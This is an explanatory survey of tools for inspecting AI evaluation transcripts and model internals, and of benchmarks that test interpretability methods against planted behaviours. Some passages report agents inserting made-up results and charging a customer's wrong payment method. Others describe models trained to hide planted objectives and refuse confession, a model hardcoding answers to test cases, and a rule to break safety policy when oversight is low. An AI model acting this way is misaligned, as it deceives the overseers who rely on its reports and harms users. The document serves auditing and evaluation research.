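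When a model answers each question several times, the software should average the runs for each question before comparing models. Three runs of 200 questions still cover only 200 questions, and counting each run as a separate question would make the confidence interval too narrow. In an example from NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, a model answers London, Berlin and Paris in three runs of a question whose reference answer is Paris, so it scores 0.33 on that question. Many evaluations of agents have no repeated runs. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each test once because some cost thousands of dollars per model.

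Splitting results into slices makes weaknesses easier to find, but it also makes it easier to mistake chance variation for a weakness. A score of 70% on a slice of 20 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way. If evaluators compare two equally good models on 20 independent slices, using a 5% significance threshold each time, the probability of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Evaluators should check a surprising result on one slice by testing new items.

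### From the average to the answers

InspectorRAGet is designed for systems that search a collection of documents and have a model answer from the passages they find. It shows average scores and the spread of scores in a chosen subset of items. For each item, it shows the question, passages, reply and individual scores. It also shows how closely different measures agree with each other, and uses Cohen's kappa to show how closely the human annotators agree.

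Fadnis and colleagues tried the dashboard on answers from three models, each judged by three people. Automatic measures ranked Mistral last, but the annotators considerably preferred it to Llama. Individual replies suggested that this was partly because Llama often began by saying it would be happy to help, which the annotators disliked. Users can also filter for questions that the dataset labels unanswerable but that a model answered with support from the passages. Some of these labels are probably wrong. The annotators rated the dataset's reference answers highest but disagreed about them more than about any model's answers. An average rating would have hidden this disagreement.

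Inspect's log viewer has a similar filter for answers marked incorrect, so a developer can read them and see whether the model or the grader was wrong. This works well for short answers, but an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of pages.

### Searching transcripts

Several tools use language models to search transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* searches stored transcripts with *scanners*, each of which looks for something specific, and shows the results in a viewer. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, finds transcripts that match a description in ordinary language. It can import Inspect logs along with their scores and reference answers.

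Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on HAL, for which they had run 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. They searched the transcripts from four benchmarks and found behaviour that the scores had hidden:

- On CORE-Bench, an agent that couldn't get a paper's code to work inserted made-up values.
- On a simulated airline help desk, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The benchmark gives this the same score of zero as a harmless failure.
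- On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents came across a task's answer online eight times, in the published dataset or in a paper. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent carried on without using it, so finding an answer is not proof of cheating.

The search also revealed that the airline test's official scaffold mistakenly included real test questions in the worked examples it gave agents. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the scores from these runs, on which they had already spent about $1,000.

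A behaviour common in failed runs didn't necessarily cause the failures. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, agents made errors using tools in 98% of failed runs, but also in every run counted as successful. On CORE-Bench, obstacles such as missing software appeared in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones, which makes them a more plausible cause. To confirm this, researchers would have to remove the obstacle and continue the run from that point, which Kapoor and colleagues could not afford.

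The language model that searches the transcripts can also be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts on each of three benchmarks and found that 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags were correct. This precision is good, but they didn't measure recall, because that would have required reading long transcripts that Docent hadn't flagged. They checked only flags for following instructions and verifying results, so the precision of the flags for cheating is unknown.

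### Following a single long run

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for seeing how a particular run unfolded, which searching thousands of transcripts for one behaviour doesn't show. The tool builds on Inspect Scout and shows the run on one timeline, with a step for each output from the agent. Some of its scanners extract recorded events, such as messages from a human operator or the number of tokens used. Others ask a language model to label what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluators defined beforehand. Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes.

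Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the timeline on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and those agents produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. The timeline showed mostly practical work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of developing hypotheses. The finished paper might not have revealed this. However, this is only one run, and the finding depends on how the evaluators defined the categories.

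The labels need checking as well. Transect describes each secondary agent's role from the instructions the agent received, which may differ from what it did. Users can have one model label a run several times, or have several models label it, and see how far the labels agree. But as with human annotators, agreement doesn't show that a label is right. Pilditch and colleagues say that showing this would require comparing the labels with ones that human experts have validated, and that the human reviewer remains responsible for the conclusions.

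### Records of secret questions

Publishing full records can ruin a test because they contain the questions and often the answers. CAIS found that agents could look up existing solutions to its programming tasks in the code's history or on the internet, so it had to hide the history and block the websites. Agents could also look up solutions in published transcripts.

HAL publishes complete transcripts in encrypted form so that programs collecting training data from the web don't pick up the answers. The same page explains how to decrypt them, so the encryption doesn't stop someone who deliberately seeks the answers.

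An organisation that must keep its questions secret can still publish the settings, costs and scores, and a hash for each item. People who hold the test can then confirm that two models answered the same questions. Outsiders can make a paired comparison without seeing the text, but they can't check whether a reference answer is wrong or a grader rejected a good reply, so someone independent needs access to the full records.

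## What does an interpretability dashboard show, and what data does it need?

Interpretability dashboards display a model's activations, often one feature at a time, and evaluation records don't include this data. Neuronpedia, an open-source website, has pages for individual features and lets visitors search more than 50 million features and similar units. One page covers feature 385 in an early layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Two newer models have labelled it, one as 'mentions of the city "Paris"' and the other as 'mentions of "Paris"'.

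### How a feature page is made

The first step is to run a collection of texts through the model. For the Paris page, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each passage was 128 tokens long, for a total of about 3.1 million tokens. The software records the model's activations at one layer for every token. In GPT-2 Small, these are a list of 768 numbers per token.

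A *sparse autoencoder* then converts each list into features. This is a small neural network that researchers have already trained on the model's activations. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the first line it multiplies the activations by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants and replaces any negative result with 0, which is what the function ReLU does. The result, f, has one number for each feature, showing how active the feature is. The second line tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training reduces a quantity such as

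(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first part is small when the rebuilt activations are accurate, and the second is small when most features are at 0. The constant λ sets the balance between them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns 3,584 activations into 16,384 features. In such autoencoders, fewer than 1% of the features are typically active at once. Having so few active pushes each feature to specialise, ideally in something people can recognise. But the features have only numbers, not names, because researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find.

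Next, the software collects the passages on which each feature is most active. The Paris feature is active on 0.013% of tokens, or about 400 of the 3.1 million.

The page also lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. It reports the change in *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. "Hilton" gets the largest increase, and "ienne" and "Attacks" are also near the top, presumably because of Paris Hilton, *Parisienne* and the Paris attacks. Dashboards usually calculate these figures by multiplying the feature's column of W_dec by the matrix that produces the model's logits. This shortcut ignores everything the later layers do.

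Finally, a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a label for it, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. Users can vote on labels and add their own. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Neuronpedia acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails. The site gives another GPT-2 feature two dissimilar labels, "the word 'Paris' in various contexts" and "instances of a specific suffix or word pattern". A feature of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the tokens it promotes include "typical", "example", "sample" and the words for "example" in Chinese and Turkish. Perhaps the feature is active just before an example, and interface manuals happen to contain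 many examples. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a newer method that might have produced a better label, which gives the labelling model the ten most promoted tokens and the 24 tokens around the strongest activation.

### Checking the label "Paris"

Suppose people read 1,000 passages and find that 50 mention Paris. A feature labelled "Paris" is active on 60 passages, 40 of which mention Paris. The label's precision is 40/60, or 0.67, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80.

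Reading the 20 other passages may suggest a better label. Suppose they all mention London, Tokyo or another capital, and that 30 passages in the whole collection mention other capitals but not Paris. The label "capital cities" then covers 80 passages, and the feature is active on 60 of them and on nothing else. That label has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, so it describes the feature better.

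Now remove those 30 passages, so that Paris is the only capital left.

| | All 1,000 passages | The 970 without other capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Passages on which the feature is active | 60 | 40 |
| "Paris": precision and recall | 0.67 and 0.80 | 1.00 and 0.80 |
| "Capital cities": precision and recall | 1.00 and 0.75 | 1.00 and 0.80 |

The feature hasn't changed, but the worse label's precision has risen to 1.00, and the two labels now score the same. Anyone who saw only these 970 passages would probably choose "Paris". More passages of the same kind wouldn't help, however carefully people labelled them.

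People can't read 1,000 passages for each of 50 million features, so software scores the labels too. One method, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, has a model predict from the label alone how active the feature will be on each token, and then correlates the predictions with the real values. Kim and colleagues use three other scores, each running from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as chance:

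- The *detection score* measures how well a model with only the label can tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.
- The *fuzz score* tests the label on individual tokens. The model has to tell passages with the activating tokens marked from passages with random other tokens marked.
- The *embedding score* needs no judge. Software converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checks whether the activating passages are closer to the label.

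A detection score can be high even when the label is too broad or the feature has low recall. Suppose a feature is active only on mentions of Paris, but its label is "capital cities". All the activating passages fit the label, and randomly chosen inactive passages seldom mention any capital, so the label scores almost perfectly. Similarly, if the feature is inactive on half of all mentions of Paris, few of those mentions will appear in a random sample of inactive passages, so the score will barely fall.

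### An interpretability illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) provided the foundational evidence that a unit's apparent meaning depends on the texts used to examine it. They studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Each neuron is one number in the model's list of activations for a sentence. They looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

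Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what various songs mean. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. Each collection on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

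Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with other neurons and a fourth collection, 624,712 sentences in all. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the software had chosen the set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the collection, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The researchers also tried random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Both people found patterns in 82% of those sets, so finding a pattern for a neuron is not evidence that the neuron is special.

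The paper's main explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of possible activations. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. The direction need not represent what they share, just as north doesn't mean German even though people in Italy's northernmost villages mostly speak it.

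Some directions were consistently related to particular words. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs had a word that became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs had this pattern in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### Do sparse autoencoders remove the illusion?

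Sparse autoencoders ought to help, since training pushes each feature towards a single concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first released in 2024, reports that some features learned only from text also responded to images of the same things, but calls this observation very preliminary.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran a stricter test with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Google's Gemma 3 27B. The test used features that had Neuronpedia labels describing a topic and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. A feature that follows the topic should also be active on the Serbian versions.

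In the deepest layer tested, the features missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" missed a sentence about China's Hu Jintao only when it was in Cyrillic. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of writing most common in the model's training data.

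The comparison with English exaggerates the problem, because Karne used English and Russian to choose the features. The difference between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this bias. However, the test measured activations only on the last token of each sentence, so some features counted as misses may have been active on earlier tokens.

Even in English, a feature can miss texts that seem to fit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had poor recall, activating on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer. People who compared some of the missed texts with the original passages judged 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for passages that did activate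 the feature. The share of features with poor recall may be higher in general, because the study had to leave out rare features and those that needed a long context.

Kim and colleagues describe a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each feature's label fitted the examples on its page, and an expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two pages.

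These studies show that a label can be accurate for the passages on its page but wrong about other texts, even when the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder. None of them relabelled the same features from several collections, which would be the closest equivalent of the 2021 experiment.

### What a feature page should provide

To let readers catch such errors, a dashboard needs to provide five things besides the label and the strongest examples.

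- *The source collection.* Neuronpedia names it on the page, which matters because the collection varies. The Paris page uses OpenWebText, and the Llama page uses a different collection, SlimPajama. If a collection has several parts, the page should also show which parts the examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts these parts for each neuron it studies, as a guard against the illusion.
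- *Examples from the whole activation range.* Kim and colleagues divide the activating passages into four bands by strength and take five from each. In the capital cities example, passages about Paris might activate the feature most strongly, and London might appear only in the lower bands.
- *Negative examples.* Some should be random and some deliberately difficult. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages that activate a similar feature but not the one on the page. For a Paris feature, these might be passages about Lyon or London.
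- *Label scores.* The same paper tests labels on different articles from those used to write them, and has two models each test the other's labels. More than one type of score is useful. According to Kim and colleagues, a high detection score with a low fuzz score suggests that the label has the right topic but misses the particular words involved.
- *Interventions.* Readers should be able to change the text or the feature and see what happens. Neuronpedia lets them enter their own text, and also strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes, which researchers call *steering*.

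Scores can't replace human inspection. Kim and colleagues had three experts each make final judgements on only about 100 of the 16,384 features in one autoencoder, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. This gave a rough estimate that 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. The hand-checked features are more informative. A rule based on score thresholds classed 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained, while each expert's session correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the features with no pattern. One of the researchers decided the right answers for this comparison with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

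Interventions can expose mistakes that examples leave open. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested a Neuronpedia label about instructions for web development by having a model write texts that matched it. None of them activated the feature, which turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. (The paper picked this case to promote its own labelling tool, so it says little about how common such mistakes are.)

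*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict which of several images would activate a feature more. Images with low activation alone couldn't separate features that tend to occur together. Adding images reconstructed after changing the feature improved the predictions in seven of eight settings. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches features to concepts that people have labelled in images, then alters one attribute at a time to test the match.

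### Truth probes

Other displays need labelled data before they can show anything at all. One is the reading from a probe, such as a score for how likely a statement is to be true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s to find information such as word classes and sentence length in activations. A simple truth probe calculates

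p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations after the model reads the statement, and w·x multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose w and b so that p is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for those labelled false. A dashboard can then colour new statements according to p.

The set should contain as many true statements as false ones, so that a probe can't do well by always giving the same answer. The words should be balanced as well, as in this set:

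| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True |
| Rome is the capital of France | False |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | True |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | False |

Each city and each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no single word reveals whether a statement is true. But "Paris" and "France" often occur together in ordinary text, so the probe might learn to recognise familiar combinations. Adding "Paris is not the capital of Italy", which is true, and "Paris is not the capital of France", which is false, makes that shortcut less useful. The dataset also needs false statements that many people repeat and true ones that few people know. Testing the probe on a subject missing from its training data, such as chemistry, can show whether it has learned anything more general than geography.

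The labels record whether a statement is true, which may differ from what the model represents as true. If the model has learned something false, a probe that reads the model correctly will disagree with the label and be scored as wrong on that item.

### Circuit graphs

A circuit graph shows the components involved in one behaviour as points and the connections between them as lines. To find these components, researchers usually need pairs of inputs that differ in one important respect. For example, the *clean* prompt could be "The capital of France is" and the *corrupt* prompt "The capital of Italy is".

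In *activation patching*, the software runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's activations with those from the corrupt prompt. It then measures how far the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" falls, using the difference between the two logits. Replacing a component that carries information about the country has a large effect, while replacing one that only handles grammar changes little because its activations are much the same in both runs. If the corrupt prompt were "My favourite food is", nearly every component's activations would differ, and the test wouldn't isolate knowledge of capitals.

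Patching every connection separately is slow. A faster method estimates each effect as

(clean activation − corrupt activation) × (change in the logit difference per unit of activation)

The software can calculate these estimates for all the connections at once. They are approximate, because the effect of a large change may not be proportional to that of a small one.

Few datasets come as matched pairs. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that can build them from an ordinary table. If the table has a column of countries and a column of capitals, the user writes the question as "The capital of {country} is" and the answer as "{capital}", and the software fills in the names from each row. For the corrupt version, the user can supply another column, or CircuitKIT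 can replace a name with another of the same type. The replacement has to change the answer. A paraphrase with the same answer doesn't help find the circuit, though it can be used later to test whether the circuit depends on the wording.

CircuitKIT then checks that both prompts have the same number of tokens, because the method subtracts activations position by position. By default it drops pairs that don't match, so it would probably drop a pair that matched France with Papua New Guinea. Dropping pairs prevents errors in the subtraction, but it could also remove many countries with long names, and the circuit would describe only the countries that remain. A dashboard should therefore list the dropped pairs.

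The library can also grade a dataset green, yellow or red before the compute-heavy search begins. It checks for problems such as duplicate pairs and answers longer than one token. It also checks for questions that the model gets wrong too often, because a model that can't name the capitals has no successful behaviour to explain.

The finished graph shows components with higher scores as larger points, and a slider hides weak connections. To judge whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, CircuitKIT interferes with everything outside it and calculates

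faithfulness = (circuit − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term is a logit difference. If the model scores 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupt one and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

The result depends heavily on the type of interference. Seth and colleagues tested a GPT-2 circuit on a task where the model has to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. The circuit scored 0.97 when they pushed the other components towards their activations on the corrupt prompt, but 0.33 when they removed those components' contributions. If a dashboard reported only one of these scores, the same graph could look nearly complete or badly incomplete. Neither score measures whether the graph contains the right components, which is easier to test on a model whose internal mechanism is already known.

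## How can interpretability tools be tested against known answers?

No one has a verified account of how an ordinary language model works internally, so researchers test interpretability tools on models they have built or trained to work in a known way, or on questions about a model's behaviour that an experiment can settle.

### Models made from a program

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into a *transformer*, the type of neural network that language models use. Researchers know what each component does because they can trace it back to a step in the program. One program reads a sequence of letters and calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the sequence c, x, a, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component marks each x, and another in the next layer uses the marks to calculate the fractions.

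Compiled models have unrealistic weights, so a tool that works on them may fail on trained models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a collection called InterpBench reduces this problem. Its makers train a new transformer to carry out the same steps in the same components as the compiled one. During training, they replace one component's activations with those from a different input and adjust the model until its output matches what the program would give after the same replacement. For example, if the component that marks each x gets its activations from the sequence c, c, a, the output should change to 0, 0, 0. Training also penalises any contribution from components outside the intended circuit.

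Khan and colleagues turned 84 of these models into a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the 163 circuit components back to the programs, described it, and assigned it one of five roles, such as *indicator* for the component that marks each x. An AI agent receives the circuit and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must describe the components and work out what task the model performs.

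Their own agent, HyVE, examines a component's activations, proposes what the component does and writes code to test the proposal, for instance by switching the component off. If the test contradicts the proposal, the agent makes a new one, up to a limit of three. The table shows results with four models running the agent.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
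| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test. Agents running on the three stronger models nearly always based their proposals on what they had observed but often failed to test those proposals properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

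An agent can also identify the task without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it which steps to follow. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it altered the model it was studying to test its ideas in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading that model.

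The ranking also changed on an ordinary model. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, after working out reference descriptions through their own experiments. Claude described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six, but Gemini, which had scored highest for descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right. It often mistook activations that merely correlated with the answer for ones that produced it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that skill on small built circuits may not carry over to ordinary models.

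Another benchmark, MIB, tests methods for finding circuits by measuring how faithfully the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. This doesn't require knowing what the components do, but the score can depend heavily on how researchers interfere with the rest of the model, as the CircuitKIT test on GPT-2 showed.

### Hidden decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help an agent predict what a model will do. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, and each model follows a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a model might answer "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

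An agent, GPT-5.1, receives ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for those inputs. It writes a hypothesis about the rule behind the decisions, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's decisions on the new inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

A model that describes its rule when asked can make a tool seem more useful than it is, because a simple question would have revealed the same thing. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and some to give only the decision. They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

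gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

The gain is how much the tool improves the best possible predictions. I is the information the tool's output provides about the new decision beyond what the agent already has, measured in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If I is 0.02, even a perfect agent can gain at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already contains its whole rule, I is 0 and no tool can improve the predictions.

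The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| What the agent received besides the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
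| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only *gradient scores* and a related method, RelP, consistently helped. Gradient scores measure how much the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" would change if the numbers representing a field changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the *logit lens*, which converts activations partway through the model into likely next tokens, made little difference.

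Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in 80 of the car-buying models. For RelP, the field being scored explained only 3% of the variation in scores, and whether that field was part of the rule explained another 56%. For the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%. Its output reflected that the text mentioned a field, such as the car's colour, but showed little about whether that field affected the decision.

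RelP revealed more than the accuracy scores show. With four-field rules, it raised accuracy only from 57% to 61%, but it raised the F-score for naming the right fields from 34% to 57%. A four-field tree has 15 decision points, and ten examples are too few to work out all the thresholds.

However, a simple program that did not use the model's internals did nearly as well as RelP. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote, which gave accuracies of 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. The program had the advantage of assuming the rule was a decision tree. Still, RelP may have helped partly by making up for the agent's weak reasoning about the examples.

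### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Researchers score a tool by how much it improves the investigator's chances. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator.

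The benchmark has 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations in which the model displayed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either on replies that revealed nothing or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

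The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. This rule is lenient because the investigator gets full credit even if the other nine guesses are wrong.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the tested model and didn't examine its internals. Success rose to 58.0% with a tool that had the tested model continue plain text outside the chat format, and to 53.2% with one that had it write the user's next message. One tested model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise. The users it imagined claimed to work for Anthropic, so the investigator tried the same claim and discovered the favouritism.

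Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the milder method against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty was especially harmful because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

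A poor result can also mean the investigator didn't use good evidence well. In one case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the investigator never used it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, so each score applies to the combination of tool and investigator.

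### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to score explanations of a model's ordinary behaviour without known answers about its internals. A good explanation should help someone predict how the model would respond to a different prompt, and researchers can check such predictions by changing the prompt.

One user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses Gemma described the upper limit wrongly, as if "max" were the largest possible result. When the researchers' AI agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names probably caused it.

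Karvonen and colleagues used the agent to find and investigate thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations. They turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit to the prompt would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep chance variation from affecting the labels, they called a claim true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and false only if it was at most 15.

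Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had access to the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

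None of the tools improved the predictions. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed it by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings the researchers tried, and no change was statistically significant. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder gave an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the true claims.

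Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of ideas, so Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that choosing between plausible explanations is often harder than thinking of one.

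The experiment has two limits. First, the tools could only read activations, because altering the model would have come close to running the experiment whose result Claude was supposed to predict. Second, all the behaviours had causes that a change to the prompt could reveal. Interpretability tools are most useful when no such check exists, for example when a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. Failure on the simpler cases suggests that the tools would also fail on these harder ones, but doesn't prove it.

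### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to planted behaviours is that the training may leave traces that natural behaviours don't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the original models on random web text. They averaged the difference over 10,000 texts for each of the first five tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations often made the model write about the subject of its training. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to favour cats began with a "cozy cat coffee".

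An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes made the models learn the intended behaviour less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more systematically. They trained three harmless behaviours into small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each behaviour in with seven different methods, adjusting the training so that the resulting models displayed it about equally often. Without this control, a behaviour might be easier to find because the model shows it more. AuditBench lacks this control,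 so the differences between its training methods are harder to interpret.

Even with the control, the training method made a large difference. Models were among the hardest to interpret when Szablewski and colleagues had mixed the behaviour into part of the original training data, which is closer to how natural behaviours arise. Models that learned a behaviour from another model's answers were harder still. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in those that had learned from another model. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training often uses unnatural text, whose style leaves its own trace.

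Mixing in unrelated data was less effective at hiding the trained behaviour than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and about as easy in four. No training method gave the hardest test for every behaviour, tool and base model. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. But the study is strong evidence against judging a tool by its success on models trained in only one way.

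Zhong and colleagues reply that failures on planted behaviours are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a model trained to follow it is unlikely to cope with a harder real audit. This is persuasive for most tools but less so for sparse autoencoders. The ones in Pando were trained before the rules were planted, so they may lack features for those rules.

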